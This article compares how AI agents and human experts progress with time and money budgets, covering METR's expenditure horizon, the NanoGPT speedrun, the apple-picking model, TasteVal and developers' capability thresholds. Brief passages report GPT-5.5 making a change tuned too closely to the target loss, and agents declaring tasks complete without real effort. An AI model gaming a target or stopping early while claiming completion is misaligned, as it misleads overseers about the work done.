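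The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text, which the model found by studying how long each training step took. Opus 4.8 also had a good idea, a shorter training schedule with a larger share of the steps in the final stage. The maintainer rejected changes that were tuned too closely to the target loss, such as GPT-5.5's change that stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Most of the acceptable changes were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer considered less useful for training other models.

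### What $3,300 means in human hours

Dividing a horizon by the hourly wage converts it into human working time. At $150 an hour, $3,300 is 22 hours and $600 is four hours.

These are the hours of human work that the money would buy, which can differ greatly from the time the agent took. If Opus 4.8 spent $10,000 evenly over five days, it had spent $3,300 after about 40 hours. A person working eight hours a day would reach 22 hours of work on the third day, so the agent would have finished sooner despite working more hours.

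People also progress less evenly than the straight line implies. Contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Only two of the six records took less than 22 hours, so if six people had each worked on one and stopped at 22 hours, their average gain would have been under 0.3%. By 28 hours, at a cost of $4,200, five of the six would have finished and the average gain would have been 1.3%, about level with Opus 4.8. This ignores anything the early finishers did with their remaining time. It suggests that the horizon for one person's one-off project is somewhat longer than METR's figure, but six records are too few to say how much longer.

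### Changing the assumed human cost

METR recalculated the two best agents' horizons using other assumed costs for a 1% gain by humans. The table shows in brackets the gain each agent had made when people caught up with it, which is the horizon divided by the assumed cost.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.32%) | $2,300 (0.92%) |
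| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.44%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost of human work changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, with most of the change between $1,000 and $2,500. If the cost is close to $1,000, people overtake both agents almost immediately, before the agents have made most of their gains. Above $2,500, Opus 4.8 has nearly stopped improving by the time people catch up, so its horizon rises roughly in proportion to the human cost. If counting the contributors' background thinking doubled the cost from $2,500 to $5,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be about $7,000.

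The $14,400 figure is an extrapolation, because METR allowed only $10,000 per run. It corresponds to an agent that stays at 1.44% after its money runs out. If Opus 4.8 had kept improving, the figure would be higher.

METR accepts that the size of the horizon is sensitive to the human estimate, but replies that the order of the models stays roughly the same. The order is the same at $2,500 and $10,000, where Opus 4.8 leads, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at $1,000. This gives METR's claim modest support, since the comparison includes only two models.

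METR also expects an error in the human cost to affect the gain at the crossing point less than it affects the horizon in dollars. This holds well for costs above $2,500, where quadrupling the cost raises Opus 4.8's gain only from 1.32% to 1.44%, but poorly for lower costs, where the gain falls to 0.12%. Costs above $2,500 are probably more relevant, since METR's estimate is more likely too low than too high.

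The wage matters less if the horizon is expressed in hours. If a 1% gain takes people 16 hours and an agent has stalled at 1.4%, people need about 22 hours to match it whatever they are paid, because a higher wage raises the horizon in dollars by the same proportion. The wage does change the horizon in hours when the agent is still improving at the crossing point. If people earned only $62.50 an hour, 16 hours of work would cost $1,000 and Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, or just under two hours.

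### When there is no crossing point

The expenditure horizon has no finite value if the agent leads at every budget, which METR expects to happen eventually. METR got the idea for the measure partly from its "apple-picking" model, in which agents can find only some kinds of improvement. An agent without that limitation might never fall behind.

For that situation, METR suggests fixing a score and comparing what people and agents pay to reach it:

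human cost of the score / agent cost of the score.

If people need $5,000 for a 2% gain and an agent needs $500, the ratio of human cost to agent cost is 10. This ratio can be calculated even when the agent is cheaper at every score, but not for a score that one side never reaches.

The July study did not measure people working with AI, but the same problem arises there. If people with an AI assistant always do better than people alone, their curves never cross either. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave participants eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a ratio of 1.8. Because everyone used AI, the pilot can't show how either group compares with people working alone.

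### Newer models on a related contest

METR's study soon no longer covered the best models. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, it did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models and research tools, has tested all three on another track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants on this track mainly improve the optimiser and its settings.

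In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), agents running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked for about two weeks with internet access. They reduced the step count to 2,930, below the human record of 2,990, but they relied on ideas from human entries, and staff intervened about 100 times. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on their baseline.

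Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers a larger test in August, with 153 runs by 18 models. The agents had no internet access and started from a version that needed 3,290 steps. By then the human record was 2,600 steps.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of best run | Share of gap to human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
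| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Fable 5 made about half of its improvement after the first day, which a 24-hour test would have missed. Prime Intellect usually ran each model at least three times and continued the most promising run, so these results are better than those of a typical attempt. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. The strongest ones did better mainly because they tested uncertain results more carefully and returned to ideas that had failed earlier.

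Nobody has estimated how much human work a 1% gain takes on this track, so these runs have no expenditure horizon. Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%, using eight processors for 8.7 days, or about 1,670 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that is about $5,000, plus the cost of running the model. If human work on this track cost $200 per 1% gain, as it did early in the speedrun, the same gain would cost $3,400, less than Fable 5's. At the later rate of $2,500 per 1%, it would cost about $43,000.

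## Why the lead changes with time, and whether it still does

At least with the models first tested, most of the six comparisons so far fit METR's description of agents that lead at low time budgets and fall behind at high ones.

| Task | Budgets | Ahead early | Ahead late | Did the AI flatten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, 2024 | 2 to 32 hours | Agents | Experts | Largely |
| PaperBench, 2025 | 1 to 48 hours | o1 | Best of three people | Yes, after about an hour |
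| Anthropic's hiring test | 2 hours or no limit | Claude Opus 4.5 | Best applicant | It slowed after two hours |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI's system | The winner | Unknown |
| CAMELYON16 | 1 or 14 minutes per slide | Best algorithm | About level | It gave one fixed set of answers |
| NanoGPT speedrun, 2026 | Up to $10,000 | Claude Opus 4.8 | People (estimated) | Largely, after a third of the budget |

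The AI led early in every case, but the evidence for a late human lead is weaker. In PaperBench, the hiring test and the AtCoder final, the person who beat the AI was the best of a group, and a typical participant might not have beaten it. AI has also since taken two of the late leads. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the average expert's eight-hour score on RE-Bench, and OpenAI's system won the two-day AtCoder final in 2026.

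### Slow starts, fast attempts and early stopping

The reading and learning that slow people down at first can take much longer than the hour or so that applicants spent on Anthropic's test. One speedrun contributor told METR that their first record took about 70 hours, most of it spent learning the code and the submission process. At METR's assumed wage, those hours would cost $10,500, more than an agent's whole budget. The six records that METR used to check its human estimate took only 5 to 40 hours each. Opus 4.8 would have led such a newcomer for the entire run.

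A person's slow start can give the agent an early lead, but it can't explain why the agent later loses that lead. Suppose a person's score curve has the same shape as an agent's but begins an hour later. The person is then always an hour behind and never moves ahead. For the ranking to reverse, the person must also improve faster than the agent later.

Trying far more programs than a person could, as Sakana AI's system did, also helps explain an agent's quick lead. It doesn't explain why the agent later loses that lead, because an agent that kept finding improvements at that speed would stay ahead.

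Some agents lose ground because they stop early. METR found that agents often declared the speedrun task complete without trying very hard, so its software prompted them to continue until they reached a large token limit. Opus 4.8 in the speedrun and o1 in PaperBench still levelled off even though their scaffolds discouraged or prevented stopping, so early stopping can't be the main reason for those two plateaus.

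### The apple-picking model

Another possibility is that agents run out of the kinds of improvement they can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, express this idea mathematically. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only the lowest ones, which make up a share λ of the total. People and agents find the apples within their reach at rates r_H and r_A per dollar, in proportion to how many remain. After people have spent x_H and agents x_A, the share of apples still on the tree is

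λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term represents the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second represents the high ones, which only people can pick. Working alone on a budget of x, an agent picks λ(1 − e^(−r_A x)), which never exceeds λ, and a person picks 1 − e^(−r_H x), which approaches 1. The agent leads at first if λr_A is greater than r_H.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can reach 40% of the apples, and that the rates per $1,000 are 1 for the agent and 0.1 for the person.

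| Spending | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 35% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 39% | 33% |
| $5,100 | 40% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

The table also shows why running an agent twice may not double its gain. The agent finds 35% of the apples with the first $2,000, but another $2,000 adds less than five percentage points. Starting the second run from scratch and merging the results doesn't help, because the second run mostly finds the same apples. A second $2,000 of human work adds 15 points, compared with 18 for the first.

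Someone with a large budget should start with the agent and switch to people when another dollar buys the same improvement from either. Cunningham and Shetty show that the switch comes after spending

(1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

on the agent. In the example this is ln 6, or about $1,790, which is well before the curves cross at $5,100. The crossing point is therefore too late a point at which to stop paying for the agent.

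The effect of previous work on the comparison depends on who did it. Earlier human work leaves fewer improvements to find at every level of difficulty, which reduces both sides' gains by the same proportion and doesn't move the crossing point. Earlier agent work removes only easy improvements, so the next agent falls behind sooner. The code that METR's agents started from already included at least one AI-generated record, which may have shortened the agents' horizons slightly.

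In the model, the person needs a larger budget to catch up as the agent's reach, λ, grows. Once the agent's progress has flattened, that budget is about −ln(1 − λ)/r_H. If the agent's reach doubles from 40% to 80% of the apples, the crossing point in the example moves from $5,100 to $16,100. If the agent can reach everything, the person never catches up. METR's review of capability metrics cites a finding by McFadyen and colleagues that newer AI models improve mainly by solving more tasks, more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. In the terms used here, that is mostly an increase in λ.

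### How well the model fits

Some evidence that agents have limited reach comes from the kinds of changes they make. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment from March 2026 in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent speed up the training of a small language model. Over two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together gave an improvement of about 11%. Many were adjustments to existing settings. In METR's speedrun test, Opus 4.8 tried dozens more settings after the last change it adopted.

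Cunningham and Shetty also compare two AI contributions to the speedrun, worth about 1.2% and 0.9%, with the human-invented optimiser Muon, which cut training time by 21%. The comparison makes the difference look larger than it is, because Muon dates from October 2024, when the code was far slower and large gains were easier to find.

The model's main weakness is that it defines a low apple as one that an agent can pick, so nobody can use it to predict where an agent's progress will flatten without first running the agent. It also assumes that one discovery never makes another easier to find, and it leaves out limits on computing power for experiments. Its measurements are imprecise too. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of what agents could find in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

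An agent can also fall behind without reaching a plateau. METR describes the newer models' speedrun gains as roughly log-linear, so each doubling of spending added a similar amount. An agent on that curve keeps improving, but a person who improves at a steady rate per dollar will eventually overtake it. The late human lead therefore depends as much on people's steady progress as on the agents' slowdown.

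### Plateaus that come from the test

Agents often keep making progress past the budget at which a standard test stops them. When AISI raised the limit from one million tokens to ten million, performance on software-engineering tasks rose by about 25%. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only after using at least ten million tokens, and the latest models scored higher still with budgets above 100 million.

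AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated cyberattack takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI estimates that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cybersecurity tasks that take humans about two hours. With a limit of 50 million, the task length rises to 14 hours. The trend in task length over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit. A test that keeps the same limit from year to year will therefore understate the newest models' abilities most.

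These results count against a strong version of the apple-picking idea. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham (2026) argued that agents generally either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. AISI's results show that a task can look impossible for an agent until its budget is ten or twenty times larger. They don't refute Cunningham, though, because even 50 million tokens may cost less than the expert's time.

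AISI also did not measure how people's scores grow with time on the same tasks, so its curves can't show who would lead at a large budget. The curves rise with each tenfold increase in tokens, which is compatible with steeply diminishing returns per token. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

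An agent's need to check its work explains much of the gain from extra time in another test. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDataBench*, asked agents to write new tasks for training a second model. A task counts only if the second model solves it in one to four of six attempts, since a task that is always or never solved teaches the model little. The strongest agent, Kimi K3, scored 0.184 out of 1 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. An agent can learn how hard its draft task is only by having the second model try it, and 45 minutes left little time for that.

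Kimi K3's returns barely diminished over this range, with each usable task costing $11.88 under the short limit and $12.62 under the long one. But the extra time may have helped mostly by giving the agent more chances to succeed. Luo and colleagues' cost figures imply that about 19% of the short attempts and 60% of the long ones produced a usable task. If four short attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 56% of the time, nearly as often as one long attempt. Luo and colleagues tested the longer limit with only one agent and had no human baseline.

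An agent can also waste time while it waits. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a scaffold that made Claude Opus 5 keep working during an experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model used its experiments about 1.4 times as efficiently, but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. The total cost was 53% higher.

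### Two AI systems that change places

The lead can also change between two AI systems. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models an hour for each of 85 tasks that involved repairing or completing scientific simulation code. After ten minutes, OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes and finished with 67.1% to Astra's 63.1%.

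| Model | Gain between 20 and 60 minutes |
|---|---|
| Astra | 2.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.0 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 30.2 points |

AI models can therefore also start slowly and then progress steadily, as people do. A human baseline taken at ten minutes could fall between Fable and Astra, and whether "AI" or people came out ahead would then depend on which model the evaluator chose.

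Fable's final lead is less certain than Astra's early one. Fable attempted each task only once, and its four-point lead could be due to chance. Geng and colleagues drew the curves from one-hour runs, which don't show what either model would do if told to finish in ten minutes. Fable also cost more, an estimated $7.90 per task compared with $3.56 for Astra, so an evaluator could run Astra twice for the price of one Fable attempt.

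### Experts and models with 40 processor hours

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether experts still overtake current models on longer work. Their benchmark, TasteVal, has eight machine-learning research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The expert or model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. The same Claude Opus 4.8 coding agent writes and runs the code for both, so a model gains nothing from being a faster programmer.

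At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the human baseline is the best attempt at each one, which favours people. The experts also had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field before they began, which removed part of the usual slow start.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares the processor time each side needs to reach the weaker side's final score. If an expert finishes with a score of 0.8 after 40 hours and a model reaches 0.8 after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. A multiplier below 1 means the expert was more efficient. The second column of figures gives the model's final score on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's result.

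| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The best experts needed only about three of their 40 hours to match o1's final result. Opus 5.5, by contrast, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it reached the expert's final score in roughly 17 hours. The intervals for Opus 5, Astra and Fable 5.1 include 1, so their leads are less certain.

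The models have also become better at using the later hours. 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after hour 30, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 typically adjusted the settings of their first working solution and made little further progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that a longer budget would put the experts ahead. When they recalculated Opus 5.5's multiplier as if every attempt had ended sooner, it stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every limit from 10 to 40 hours. On the four tasks where they plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 did better than people at lower cost throughout the range they observed, so it had no finite expenditure horizon.

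Opus 5.5 won despite proposing fewer experiments than the best experts, averaging 24 per attempt to their 49. The counts aren't fully comparable, because people usually tested one change at a time, while at least one model, Fable 5.1, often combined several training runs in one experiment.

New ideas didn't decide the outcome either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the research literature. Nor did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of them combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known component. In the apple-picking model, an agent falls behind because people go on to pick the high apples. If experts rarely pick those within 40 processor hours, an agent that can reach only the low ones may never lose its lead.

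### Where people still finish ahead

TasteVal gives quick and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models without showing them their scores or how the scores were calculated. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, which would put it behind the experts. But the experts could see their scores, and they would probably have done worse without them too. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

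Agents did much worse when they had to decide what would count as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional credits for experiments. The original papers' authors graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

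More time would probably not have rescued either paper. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000, although they could see how much remained and had instructions to use it. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, nearly all the same failures recurred.

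*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports that the researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they locked into early conclusions and couldn't use feedback. A better scaffold might fix the second problem, for example by making the agent start again from a different idea, but it would help less if the agent had no better idea.

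The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Those agents could not do in six days what the original authors had done in months, but the study doesn't show whether people would have done better in six days.

The pattern of agents leading early and people leading later no longer holds for the best models on tasks with a quick automatic score, at least within time budgets like those in TasteVal and the 2026 AtCoder final. It may still hold for problems that people have already optimised heavily, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, although METR's evidence there ends with Opus 4.8. In open-ended research, people probably still produce the better final result. Whether agents lead early there is unknown, because Kirgis and colleagues graded only the finished papers, and unfinished research is hard to score.

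## Human hours as the pass mark in capability tests

Developers who need to decide whether a model is dangerous usually compare it with the score a person reached after a stated number of hours, rather than with a whole curve of human scores over time. A model passes the test if it beats that score. In its review of capability metrics, METR describes this as choosing a reference score and finding the human time needed to reach it. The model gets its own fixed time budget, which may differ from the human one, so a model that passes a "40-hour" mark may have worked for 40 hours or for 40 minutes.

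### Anthropic's marks of 1 to 40 hours

A system card is the report on safety and capabilities that a developer releases with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists six AI research tasks with pass marks equivalent to 1 to 40 hours of human work. In one task, the model speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Anthropic compares Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.7 and with Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time.

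| Task | Pass mark | Human hours | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (best run) | 4×, 200×, 300× | 1, 8, 40 | 372× | 431× | 449× |
| Forecasting a time series (error) | Below 5.3 | 40 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 |
| Speeding up model training (average) | Above 4× | 4–8 | 51× | 70× | 69× |
| The same, from faster starting code | Above 4× | 4–8 | No result | 8.4× | 14.2× |
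| Training a four-legged robot (best score) | Above 12 | 4 | 24.7 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% | 40 | 70.4% | 85.3% | 80.9% |

Opus 5 misses two of the 40-hour marks, those for forecasting and the compiler. Opus 4.7 passed the forecasting mark, although Opus 5 has the highest score Anthropic has measured on its general capability index. A single pass mark can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

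The hour labels are also rough. Anthropic gives both versions of the training task the same pass mark, but the second version starts from code that is already fast. Making that code four times faster would probably take a person longer than four to eight hours.

Pass marks also can't show how far a model has exceeded them. On the kernel task, people's speedup rose from 4× at hour 1 to 200× at hour 8, but only to 300× by hour 40. The time they would need to match Opus 5's 449× depends on how that trend continues. If every further fivefold increase in time added another 100×, they would need about 440 hours. If it multiplied the speedup by 1.5, they would need about 200 hours, and if they had reached a plateau at 300×, they would never match it.

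Anthropic used all six marks to help judge whether a model could automate AI research. Its safety policy sets that threshold at a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The tasks served to rule this out, since a model that failed them almost certainly lacked the necessary skills, though one that passed might still lack others. Recent models pass nearly all of them, so Anthropic now reports the results only for comparison.

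Passing a 40-hour mark on one task is also weak evidence of how a model will do on other long tasks. In a test that no people attempted, Anthropic gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

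Anthropic's decision now rests mainly on whether Opus 5could replace its staff in daily work, and on whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. The second measure is also uncertain. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for the later Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.5 times or more. In November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times, just short of a doubling. METR's Ajeya Cotra still thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

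### Thresholds without hours

Other developers have expressed similar thresholds differently. In its safety framework, OpenAI warns of a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D" (quoted in Buntz, 2025, *OpenAI framework*), which concerns the pace of a whole field rather than the length of a task. Google DeepMind's reference score on RE-Bench isn't tied to a fixed number of hours either.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal OpenAI survey preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a 2024 model. Their answers depend on what they value in an assistant, so the result doesn't convert into a number of human hours.

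OpenAI did use human time to define a research goal, though it attached no safety measure to that goal. It wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 that could carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI announced that month in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

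METR's time horizon combines many pass marks into one number. METR times people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For two people who took two and eight hours, this is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, compared with an ordinary average of five, so a slow attempt has less influence. Kwa and colleagues report that in the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks.

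An agent then attempts every task, currently six times, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success p from the human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits h and β to the results, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble others in the collection. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

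The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so the horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). METR's first results put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.59, and the curve then predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete 72% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks.

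The choice of success rate can also change how a new model compares with old ones. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon METR had measured at a 50% success rate, but at 80% it was about level with older models. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, so its current figures for Opus 4.5 may differ.

### How the timing rules change the result

The formula uses only the ratio of t to h, so if every human time in the collection doubled, each agent's horizon would double without any change in what the agent could do. The rules for timing people therefore affect the result directly.

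METR paid its testers for up to eight hours per task and timed only the successful attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people finish a task in three and five hours, while two others give up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.9 hours. Counting each failure as eight hours, the least those people could have needed, raises the mean to 5.6 hours. If every task's time rose by the same proportion, the agent's horizon would be 44% longer. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues kept the rule partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or the wrong expertise.

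The choice of people to time can matter more. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to repair the staff's code. If staff times replaced contractor times on every task, a 12-hour time horizon would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. That range comes from only four repairs, and the gap would probably be smaller on tasks that need less knowledge of a particular project. The agents' results on those repairs fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

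Estimated times can be badly wrong. METR tested the estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, by timing people on four that annotators had expected to take under 15 minutes. METR had converted that label to 3.9 minutes per repair, but people took 33 minutes on average and up to 84. The estimates for two longer repairs were close to the measured times. Such underestimates of short repairs probably explain why Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of under a minute on SWE-bench Verified but more than six minutes on METR's own tasks.

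The agent's budget also affects the result. Kwa and colleagues say only that their token limits were high enough for success rates to level off. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have, so larger budgets would often still have been cheap. AISI's higher token limit lengthened the 80% horizon on its cybersecurity tasks about sevenfold. METR quotes AISI as explaining that it kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in some results because the models otherwise succeed too often to calculate a horizon. In those results, the limit serves partly to keep the test difficult.

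### What an eight-hour horizon means

An agent with an eight-hour horizon has a predicted 50% chance of completing a task that takes people eight hours. The agent usually works several times faster. News reports sometimes confuse the human's time with the agent's. Fortune (2026) wrote of tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but OpenAI's figures were estimates of how long a person would take.

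An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent beats an expert who has eight hours. Human times on METR's tasks roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the geometric mean is also the median. If every expert eventually succeeded, half of them would finish an eight-hour task within eight hours, so the agent would be about level with them. More experts would finish if they had 16 hours, but the horizon doesn't show whether the agent would also improve with more time. It also doesn't show who would produce the better solution, because each attempt only passes or fails.

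When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for METR's own human testers in the same way as for the models, it was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded giving up early. A model with a two-hour horizon had therefore overtaken the testers as METR measured them, but this doesn't show that it would overtake experts who are determined to finish.

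The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or resources that can run out. The average task had 3.2 of these kinds, while writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Among tasks of similar length, each additional kind lowered the agents' success rate by about eight percentage points.

### The latest horizons

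METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had too few failures to set an upper limit. In May, METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable when measured with this collection.

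METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.4 times a year at the 207-day doubling time found in the 2025 study.

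The human times for the new tasks are at least partly estimates, so the week-long horizon is less certain than the shorter horizons that METR based on timed attempts. The week-long horizon also applies to work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included tasks that depend on judgment and that the models did poorly on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

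### OpenAI's success rates on its own research

OpenAI has applied the same idea to tasks that its researchers give agents in their daily work. Its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, gives the share of these tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these figures into a rough horizon. With the two groups treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the curve reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours for the October figures and about 50 minutes for the March figures. The horizon would then have doubled roughly every five months. However, each curve rests on only two points, and the March horizon also depends on extending the curve to tasks shorter than those in the table.

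A horizon of about two hours is far below a working week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. The OpenAI figures support him for OpenAI's own research, but they don't show that METR mismeasured its tasks. Those tasks are self-contained and come with full instructions, while a researcher's request to an agent may leave out much of what a colleague would already know.

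The results in OpenAI's September report are uncertain partly because an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, OpenAI left out unclear cases, and the hours were estimates. OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. If researchers now delegate more of the work that agents do well, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

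The success rate in the September report includes only unaided work. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Including the assisted successes would more than double the rate for that period.

Success rates varied more by type of work than by length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. This 54-point gap is about five times the October gap between the two task lengths. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Monitoring may take a person hours mainly because the training run is slow, so a long human time doesn't always indicate a difficult task.

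## Which time budget a fair threshold should use

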